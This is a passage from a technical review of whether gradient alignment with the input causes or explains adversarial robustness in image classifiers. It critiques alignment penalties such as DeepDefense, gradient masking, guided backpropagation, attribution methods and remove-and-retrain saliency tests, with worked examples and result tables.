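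Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and found that its centroids became more aligned with the inputs as its test accuracy rose. This result supports a view that predicts structured gradients without a manifold, but it is weaker evidence about saliency maps of single classes, because a centroid sums the gradients of all the class scores. On tabular data, the average alignment stayed well below one, even with their modified method.

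Modular addition can also test copying against the Lipschitz view. Suppose we code each number as a list of zeros with a single one, so that an input has two ones and a length of $\sqrt2$. Replacing one of the two numbers changes the answer and moves the input by $\sqrt2$, so the original and changed inputs can't both have margins above 0.71. If the network has no offset and its linearised margin is accurate, the cosine of the gradient with the input is then at most 0.5 for at least one of them, whereas a perfect copy would give 1.

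The two views also predict different values for individual entries of the gradient. If the gradient copies the input, it is zero at every number absent from the input, whereas if it points away from the nearest boundary, it should be negative at the number whose insertion would produce the rival answer. One could check this by computing the gradient of the lead in an adversarially trained network for every pair of numbers, without asking anyone whether the map looks interpretable. Nobody appears to have done this test either.

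## Does training a network for alignment make it robust?

In the experiments described so far, researchers made a network robust and then examined its gradient, so the results can't show whether alignment contributes to robustness or merely accompanies it. Researchers have also trained networks to have aligned gradients and then attacked them. If margin and alignment are the same quantity, as they are in a bias-free linear classifier, these networks should be robust.

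### The alignment penalty

Etmann and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to the training loss. With $g$ as the gradient of a class score, it is

$$\lambda\left(\|x\|^2\|g\|^2-\langle x,g\rangle^2\right).$$

The penalty equals $\lambda\|x\|^2$ times the squared length of the part of the gradient perpendicular to the image, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if the gradient is a multiple of the image. They did not test it, and they warned that its first term is a gradient-norm penalty. A network trained this way might become robust because its gradient got shorter, whatever its direction.

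In the two-pixel example with $\lambda=1$, the fragile weight vector $(-3.7,\,3.4)$ has a penalty of 625 at the image $(3,4)$. Dividing the whole vector by ten lowers the penalty to 6.25 and leaves the margin at 0.5. Dividing only the part perpendicular to the image by ten also lowers the penalty to 6.25, but raises the margin to 3.5. Shortening the whole gradient doesn't raise the margin of a bias-free linear classifier. It can in a network with biases, because the offset may preserve the top class's lead while the gradient shrinks. GrokAlign's penalty on the Jacobian can likewise fall because the gradient gets shorter or because it aligns better with the image. A penalty on the cosine falls only with better alignment, because the cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length.

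### DeepDefense

*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) adds $\beta\,(1-\cos\theta)$ to the loss, where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the gradient of the loss. It also applies this term inside the network, using the angle between a layer's features and the gradient of the loss with respect to those features. This is meant to stop a small perturbation from growing as it passes through the layers.

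Lin and colleagues argue that aligning the gradient with the input makes a network robust. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\langle\nabla L,\delta\rangle$, which is zero if the gradient is parallel to the input and $\delta$ is perpendicular to it. They don't count perturbations along the input as a threat, because these mostly rescale features that are already there.

They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked only the test images that every network classified correctly. The table gives the percentage of these images still classified correctly after some of the attacks. FGSM takes a single step along the sign of the loss gradient, and APGD is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. Targeted APGD tries to make the network predict particular wrong classes. The Square attack makes random changes to the image and uses only the network's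 outputs.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Alignment in the first layer | DeepDefense (first three layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.4 | 53.2 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Projected gradient descent | 8.3 | 24.6 | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| APGD | 0.1 | 42.5 | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| Square | 8.1 | 27.9 | 54.3 | 57.3 |
| Targeted APGD | 0.0 | 28.0 | 21.5 | 19.4 |

DeepDefense beats adversarial training by about 25 points under FGSM and 15 under APGD, but does almost 9 points worse under targeted APGD. Lin and colleagues mention "a slight drop in accuracy" on clean images but give no figures, so the size of the drop is unknown.

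The alignment is also much weaker on new images. With DeepDefense, the cosine is about 0.94 on training images but 0.54 on test images, or 0.47 when only the first layer is aligned. The part of the gradient perpendicular to the input is about a third as long as the whole gradient at a cosine of 0.94, and 84% as long at 0.54. Most of the sensitivity that alignment is meant to remove is therefore still present on the test images, which are the ones attacked. Lin and colleagues suggest augmenting the training data, but in the GrokAlign experiments augmentation lowered alignment on the training images.

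Even the test cosine of about 0.5 is far above the 0.03 that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues measured on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, though they used the gradient of the top score. If alignment and margin were the same quantity, DeepDefense should be many times more robust than adversarial training, but it is less robust under the targeted attack.

The argument is also only first-order. For example, the lead $r\cos 100\theta$, in polar coordinates, is positively one-homogeneous. At $\theta=0$ its gradient is exactly parallel to the input, and the linearised margin is the input's full length. Yet the label changes at an angle of $\pi/200$, after a step of only 1.6% of that length. Perfect alignment at a point therefore guarantees little unless the gradient changes slowly around it, and a cosine penalty at the training images doesn't control how quickly it changes. Rodríguez-Muñoz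 and colleagues measured this rate of change on ImageNet by dividing the largest curvature of the loss by the length of its gradient. The average was about 10,000 for an ordinary transformer and 2 for both of their robust ones.

### The sign of the cosine

The DeepDefense penalty is lowest at a cosine of +1, where the loss gradient points in the same direction as the image. For a bias-free ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, this is impossible on any correctly classified image. The loss gradient is $\sum_k p_k\nabla f_k-\nabla f_y$, and Euler's theorem turns its inner product with the image into scores:

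$$\langle x,\nabla L\rangle=\sum_k p_k f_k-f_y.$$

The sum is an average of the scores, weighted by the class probabilities. If the correct class $y$ has the highest score, the average cannot exceed that score, so the inner product is never positive. With scores of 4, 1 and 0, for example, the average is 3.79 and the inner product is −0.21. Scaling the image up widens the correct class's lead and lowers the loss, so the loss gradient makes an obtuse angle with the image. The penalty could then raise the cosine to zero at most, which would make the gradient perpendicular to the image.

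Lin and colleagues trained with squared error instead. If the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the same calculation gives

$$\langle x,\nabla L\rangle=2\Big(\sum_k f_k^2-f_y\Big),$$

which is positive if, for instance, the correct score is slightly above 1. Scaling the image up then pushes the score further past its target, which raises the loss but doesn't threaten the label. (Their convolutional layers have biases, so the formula is only approximate for them.) A cosine of −1 would serve the argument about perpendicular perturbations equally well, and they give no reason for preferring +1.

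The choice matters because most attacks are designed to raise a loss. An attack that increases the squared error of such a network starts by increasing the image's contrast, which is harmless. Part of the perturbation may also be lost, since pixels that are already black or white can't get darker or brighter. In a second experiment, on Fashion-MNIST, FGSM with the same settings produced an average squared change of 0.106 against the adversarially trained network and 0.057 against DeepDefense. Clipping at the ends of the pixel range is a likely reason for the difference.

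### Hidden gradients

A defence can defeat gradient-based attacks by making the gradient useless to the attacker, even though adversarial examples still exist close to the original inputs. One warning sign is that an attack without access to gradients succeeds more often than one with access. In the CIFAR-10 table, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks each have similar accuracy under projected gradient descent and under the gradient-free Square attack. DeepDefense shows the warning sign, with 57% accuracy under Square and 75% under projected gradient descent.

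On Fashion-MNIST the difference is larger. Under projected gradient descent, DeepDefense keeps 93% accuracy and adversarial training keeps 61%, but under the Square attack the order reverses, with 48% for DeepDefense and 64% for adversarial training. Lin and colleagues concede that aligning gradients probably doesn't protect strongly against attacks that don't use them. They also found that DeepFool needed perturbations 20 to 30 times as large to fool their network as to fool an ordinary one. But DeepFool also follows the gradient, so the larger perturbations may only mean that it moved in the wrong direction.

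The targeted attack may succeed because the penalty acts on the loss gradient, which is only one weighted sum of the score gradients, whereas the margin depends on the gradient of the lead. For example, suppose a bias-free linear network with two classes gives the image $(3,4)$ scores of 1.01 and 0.01, the targets are 1 and 0, and both score gradients are parallel to the image. Both scores are too high by 0.01, so the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the sum of the two score gradients. Adding $(-4,3)$ to one score gradient and subtracting it from the other changes neither the scores nor this sum, so the loss gradient still has a cosine of exactly +1 with the image. But the gradient of the lead gains a perpendicular part of length 10, and the margin falls from 5 to 0.1.

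An attack adapted to the defence could follow the gradient of the lead, or remove the component along the image from each step. Lin and colleagues ran no such attack. They do list AutoAttack, but in their table even the ordinary network keeps 86% accuracy under it. Targeted APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, reduces that network's accuracy to zero on its own, so the AutoAttack run must have used a much smaller budget or failed.

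By contrast, when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked a network trained with a gradient-norm penalty, doubling the number of attack steps raised the success rate by only 0.02%. Perturbations made for an adversarially trained network left it with 64% accuracy, compared with 54% for those made with its own gradients. If its gradients had made nearby adversarial examples hard to find, the borrowed perturbations might well have been more effective. Its accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew.

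DeepDefense seems to give some real robustness, because Square and targeted APGD both succeed less often against it than against an ordinary network. Lin and colleagues report that a gradient-norm penalty alone was less effective, but give no figures. The results don't establish that alignment with the image causes the gain, or support the claim that DeepDefense beats adversarial training.

### Gradients trained towards other pictures

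Other experiments give the gradient a target that is not the image itself. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to match the saliency maps of an adversarially trained network and to keep their gradients small. This improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by more than a penalty on the Jacobian alone, so direction seems to matter as well as length. But the targets came from a robust network, and copying its gradients may simply copy its robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that smoothed versions of the targets worked even better than the originals. (Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, used saliency maps to construct training perturbations, which doesn't test alignment.)

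Ganz and colleagues choose a target direction for every image $x$ and class $t$ without using a robust network. They penalise the gradient of the class's score by one minus its cosine with the target. Three of their four types of target are the directions $r_t-x$ mentioned earlier, where $r_t$ represents class $t$. The fourth is a diffusion model's estimate of the gradient of the log-density of noisy images in class $t$, minus its estimate for noisy images in general. By Bayes' rule, this difference estimates the gradient of the log-probability of the class.

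They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Euclidean attack, length 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Towards one fixed image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Towards the class mean | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Towards the nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Towards the diffusion target | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
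| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

These gains are more credible than those of DeepDefense because AutoAttack includes targeted and gradient-free attacks, but clean accuracy fell by 12 to 15 points. A heavier alignment penalty increased robustness, as did adding the penalty to adversarial training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, training with the diffusion target gave 66% accuracy under the Euclidean attack, compared with 46% for adversarial training. A vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 kept 61% with the diffusion target, but only 14% to 15% with the three simpler targets.

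Ganz and colleagues conclude that perceptually aligned gradients imply robustness. Their experiment shows that a penalty on gradient direction can make a network robust without perturbed images. But the reason may not be that the gradients resemble something meaningful, because the targets they are trained to match are gradients of robust classifiers. The target $r_t-x$ is the gradient of $-\tfrac12\|x-r_t\|^2$, and a classifier that uses this as its score for class $t$ picks the class whose representative $r_t$ is closest. If the representatives are the class means, this is the nearest-centroid classifier, which the boundary-tilting view already predicts to be robust. The diffusion target is the gradient of the best classifier for noisy images. In the Gaussian model, that classifier is exactly the robust one at a suitable noise level.

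None of the targets is the input image itself, so the robustness gains don't specifically support the margin identity. For the difference between two class scores, the $-x$ in the fixed-image and class-mean targets cancels, leaving only the difference between the two classes' representatives.

### Alignment that changes no decisions

An aligned class-score gradient doesn't guarantee robustness. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a result of Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of an ordinary classifier can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function to every class score, as was done above to destroy alignment. This can also create alignment, since adding $5\|x\|^2$ adds $10x$ to every class's gradient. If the two class scores of the two-pixel fragile classifier have gradients $(-1.85,\,1.7)$ and $(1.85,\,-1.7)$,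 this addition gives the top class's saliency map a cosine of 0.999 with the image but leaves the margin at 0.5.

So when a penalty on score gradients does produce robustness, the robustness must come from how training satisfies the penalty. Some evidence comes from ImageNet, where Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a vision transformer to align its class gradients with a map of the image's edges. It kept 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, far more than an ordinary transformer but less than one trained with the gradient-norm penalty or adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 76.8%. They take the gain in robustness as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

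Two variants failed. The first trained the network to align its loss gradient with the image's edges, but the cosine between them was still zero after 27 epochs. The second aligned the saliency map, which shows the gradient's absolute values, with the edges. This optimisation succeeded, but the network was not robust. The gradient had the right size at the edges, but its sign flipped back and forth between neighbouring pixels. The map therefore resembled the image's outlines, although the gradient was still a fine-grained pattern of the kind that photographs barely contain.

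The edge map has no negative values, so the version that worked also pushed the gradient to keep one sign along each edge, which makes it smoother. This smoothness, rather than the gradient's resemblance to the input, may explain much of the gain in robustness. Training towards the edges of an unrelated photograph would test this, because the gradient would be just as smooth but would not resemble its input.

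## Does a gradient that resembles the image explain the decision better?

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network so that its saliency maps traced edges. The maps came to resemble the image, but the network stayed fragile. So a map can resemble the image without revealing important properties of the network, such as its fragility.

### Guided backpropagation

To compute a gradient, software passes a signal backwards from the class score to the pixels. The signal continues through a ReLU unit only if the unit was on. Guided backpropagation also sets the signal to zero wherever it is negative. The resulting pictures are much sharper than ordinary saliency maps, but they are not gradients of the score.

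Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what this change does in a network with random weights. The network has one layer of convolutional filters, ReLU units and a layer of output weights. All weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. A filter $w$ responds to an image patch $y$ if $\langle w,y\rangle>0$, and the filters that respond point, on average, towards the patch:

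$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1(\langle w,y\rangle>0)\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}.$$

The true gradient multiplies each of these filters by an output weight that is as likely to be negative as positive, so the copies of the patch cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive output weights, so the copies add up and the patches together roughly reproduce the image. This happens for every class, even though the network is untrained.

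In a trained network the recovery is only partial, because the filters ignore patches that contain no edges or other familiar patterns. Nie and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation picture hardly changed when they gave the last, fully connected layers of a trained network random weights. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The saliency map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation picture stayed almost the same.

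A robust network's saliency map is a true gradient, so its resemblance to the image must come from training. That resemblance is still not good evidence that the map explains the decision. A normal-aligned network's maps are also correct gradients, but they copy the training image for every class. Their layout is therefore no more informative about the chosen class than that of guided backpropagation maps.

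### Splitting the score among the pixels

The best argument that alignment helps to explain decisions comes from Euler's theorem, which splits the score of a bias-free ReLU network exactly into contributions, each a pixel times its gradient entry. Take a network with three pixels and two hidden units:

$$f(x)=2\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-x_3)-3\max(0,\,x_2-x_1+x_3).$$

At $x=(3,4,0)$ the units output 7 and 1, so the score is 11. The gradient is $(5,-1,-5)$, and multiplying it by the input pixel by pixel gives contributions of 15, −4 and 0, which add up to 11. The third pixel's contribution is 0 because the pixel is black, although brightening it would lower the score. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* lists this as a limitation of the method.

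Adding a bias of −2 to the first unit and 1 to the second changes their outputs to 5 and 2 and lowers the score to 4. The gradient and the contributions stay the same, so the contributions still add up to 11. The difference of −7 is the offset term, which belongs to no pixel. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) describes another way to find this term, by freezing the on–off pattern and feeding in an all-zero image. The units then output −2 and 1, and the score is $2(-2)-3(1)=-7$.

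In practice, biases create a large difference between input times gradient and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a black image to the input. Without biases, the gradient is the same at every brightness of the image, so the two methods give the same contributions. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* compared them on three ImageNet architectures. They differed by 79% to 98% on average with biases and by at most 1.2% without, which came from numerical approximation. Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the five highest scores) by only 0.2 to 1.4 points.

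The split is just as exact for a fragile bias-free network, but alignment affects how much the contributions cancel. At the two-pixel image $(3,4)$, a fragile classifier with weights $(-3.7,\,3.4)$ and a robust one with weights $(0.3,\,0.4)$ both give a score of 2.5. The contributions are −11.1 and 13.6 for the fragile classifier, and 0.9 and 1.6 for the robust one. The score is therefore 10% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values for the fragile classifier and 100% for the robust one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this share is at least the cosine between image and gradient. High alignment therefore guarantees little cancellation, but the cosines estimated for robust ImageNet networks are so small that the bound still allows almost complete cancellation.

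Etmann and colleagues found opposite trends on ImageNet and MNIST, which shows that robust training can also change how much of the score the pixels account for.

### Sensitivity, contribution and the nearest boundary

A gradient shows how the score would change as the pixels change, and input times gradient shows what makes up the score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves that no saliency map can show both in general. On one linear piece, a score computed from $D$ pixels has $D$ weights and an offset, one more number than a map can hold. So a map that stays the same across the piece, as the gradient does, can't always recover the score.

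The same paper illustrates a failure of integrated gradients with a function that equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are above 1. The method assigns $x_1$ and $x_2$ contributions of 10 and 6 at $(4,4)$, but 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5,\,1.5)$. The ranking reverses, although the function responds three times as strongly to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ at both points.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue that an explanation of a label should describe the nearest decision boundary. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved, the gradients at the image and at its nearest boundary point differ by at most $\lambda\rho(x)$, where the margin $\rho(x)$ is the distance between the two points. They conclude that robust networks have better maps because their gradients vary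 less. But a larger margin loosens this bound, so the bound tightens only if $\lambda$ falls faster than the margin grows.

The measured difference between the two gradients on ImageNet photographs was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.41 for one trained against Euclidean perturbations. Two vectors of length one can't differ by more than 2, so these figures also reflect the lengths of the gradients, and the shorter gradients of robust networks may account for much of the drop. The share of the saliency map inside the box around the labelled object was 0.47 for the ordinary network and 0.60 for the robust one. The robust network's map is therefore more useful for finding the object, but a faithful map of a network that relies on the background should highlight the background.

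### Removing pixels and retraining

In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon tested whether the highest-ranked pixels in a saliency map matter for classification. They ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by the loss gradient, or by input times gradient. In the remove-and-retrain test, they replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with a constant, trained three new networks on the altered images and averaged their test accuracy. In the keep-and-retrain test, they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels instead.

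Let $A(q)$ be the accuracy after replacing a fraction $q$ of the pixels, and $A_{\text{rand}}(q)$ the accuracy when the ranking is random. The two scores are

$$\mu_{\text{remove}}=\int (A_{\text{rand}}-A)\,dq,\qquad \mu_{\text{keep}}=\int (A-A_{\text{rand}})\,dq.$$

A score of zero means the map does no better than chance. A good map scores high in both tests, because removing its top pixels lowers accuracy more than removing random pixels does, and removing its bottom pixels lowers accuracy less.

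Kim and colleagues trained networks with a range of Euclidean and $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Both scores correlated strongly with the budget, except for the plain gradient's score in the keep test under Euclidean training. Input times gradient scored better than the gradient alone. With the same exception, accuracy on clean images fell almost monotonically as the scores rose. A larger budget drives both changes, so the correlation doesn't prove that better maps require lower accuracy.

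*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* extends the evidence to four datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by gradient and kept only a tenth of them. The accuracy advantage of keeping the highest-ranked pixels rather than the lowest-ranked ones was roughly 10 to 30 points larger for robust networks than for ordinary ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the gradients of ordinary networks mostly ranked pixels no better than chance or the weights of a linear model, which are the same for every image.

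Kim and colleagues take their result to mean that robust gradients better reflect the network's internal representation. The test can't establish that, because the network being explained only supplies the ranking, and the new networks may use pixels that it ignored. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* raises the same objection. A high score shows that the map marks pixels useful for the task. The tests with added distractors are better evidence of what the network itself uses, because the researchers knew which parts carried the label.

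### Stable maps and stable predictions

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi asked in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* whether a map stays the same when the image changes slightly. They start from a model with a single unit, $f(x)=H(\langle w,x\rangle)$, whose gradient is $H'(\langle w,x\rangle)\,w$. By the mean value theorem and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\le \sup_t|H''(t)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|.$$

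Saliency maps are therefore stable if the activation function has little curvature and the weights are small. For the smooth activation $H(t)=\ln(1+e^t)$, the curvature is at most 1/4, so with $w=(3,4)$ the gradient changes by at most 6.25 times the distance the input moves.

This model is too simple to explain changes in what a saliency map shows. Its gradient always lies along $w$, so only the brightness of the map can vary, and rescaling the map for display would remove that variation. The bound also fails for ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

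In their experiments, Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary and $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training on 1,000 test images per dataset. Adversarial training made the maps sparser. It also made them more stable when Gaussian noise changed the image but not the label, as measured by the structural similarity between the two maps. A second measure, relative output stability, went the wrong way. It divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores $z$, and takes the worst case over nearby images with the same label:

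$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{\big\|\big(\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x')\big)/\nabla f(x)\big\|}{\|z(x)-z(x')\|}.$$

The division in the numerator is entry by entry, and lower values are better. The last column below gives a faithfulness score for the same maps. It measures how far the original network's output falls, without retraining, when noisy interpolation replaces the highest-ranked pixels.

| Dataset (ordinary → adversarial training) | Clean accuracy | Relative output stability (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
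|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 11.03 → 13.12 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 2.33 → 2.55 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 2.74 → 2.88 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations change even when the predictions don't. This result may instead come from their formula, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores. Robust training flattens the scores, which shrinks the denominator. If an ordinary network's map changes by 20% while its scores change by 0.1, the ratio is 2. If a robust network's map changes by 10% while its scores change by 0.02, the ratio is 5, although its map is more stable. Sparsity can also inflate the numerator, because a change from 0.01 to 0.02 in a faint pixel counts as much as a change from 1 to 2 in a bright one. The cosine between the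 maps before and after the change would avoid both problems.

To remedy this, they blur the network's internal feature maps with a Gaussian filter during adversarial training. This lowered the ratio on all three datasets, to 11.77, 2.54 and 2.77, and kept nearly all of the sparsity.

They also showed plain gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in the classification was 2.02 with maps from ordinary networks, 3.08 with maps from adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with added blurring. The students trusted the classification more when the maps were clearer, even though the faithfulness of plain gradients had barely changed on those two datasets, which is the risk that guided backpropagation illustrates. Integrated gradients did become more faithful on CIFAR-10, from 0.42 to 0.49.

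### What the margin and tilting views predict

The margin identity explains why input times gradient accounts for the whole score when there is no offset. It does not predict which pixels contribute most, so it gives no reason for the retraining scores to rise. It also relates the margin to the gradient at a single image, so it does not show whether the saliency maps of neighbouring images agree.

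Kim and colleagues suggest that removing tilt may explain their retraining results as well as the look of the maps. This explanation works for tilt that doesn't improve accuracy. If an ordinary network's gradient consists largely of patterns it picked up by overfitting, removing those patterns should improve the ranking of pixels. But the clean accuracy of their networks fell, which suggests that robust training also removed useful tilt, and this can make the ranking worse. In the Gaussian example of a visible shape and a faint texture, the fragile classifier ranks the texture first. Removing the texture and retraining raises the error rate from almost zero to 16%. The robust classifier ranks the shape first, and removing the shape and retraining barely changes the error rate because the texture still identifies the class. The remove-and-retrain test would therefore favour the fragile map.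 In photographs, faint patterns probably spread over many pixels instead of occupying one coordinate, so removing pixels may not separate them from visible shapes in this way.

Linear theory partly explains the exception for Euclidean training. An $\ell_\infty$ limit gives zero weight to pixels where the classes differ little, which also produces the sparsity that Lunk and colleagues analyse. The lowest-ranked pixels should therefore be safe to remove. A Euclidean limit only shrinks those weights. This helps explain why Euclidean maps do worse in the keep test, but not why a larger budget brings no steady improvement.

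Neither the margin view nor the tilting view predicts the gain in stability under noise. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so its map is stable however far its boundary tilts. In a deep network, stability depends on how quickly the gradient turns between neighbouring images. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary, which would help, but this finding does not follow from either view.
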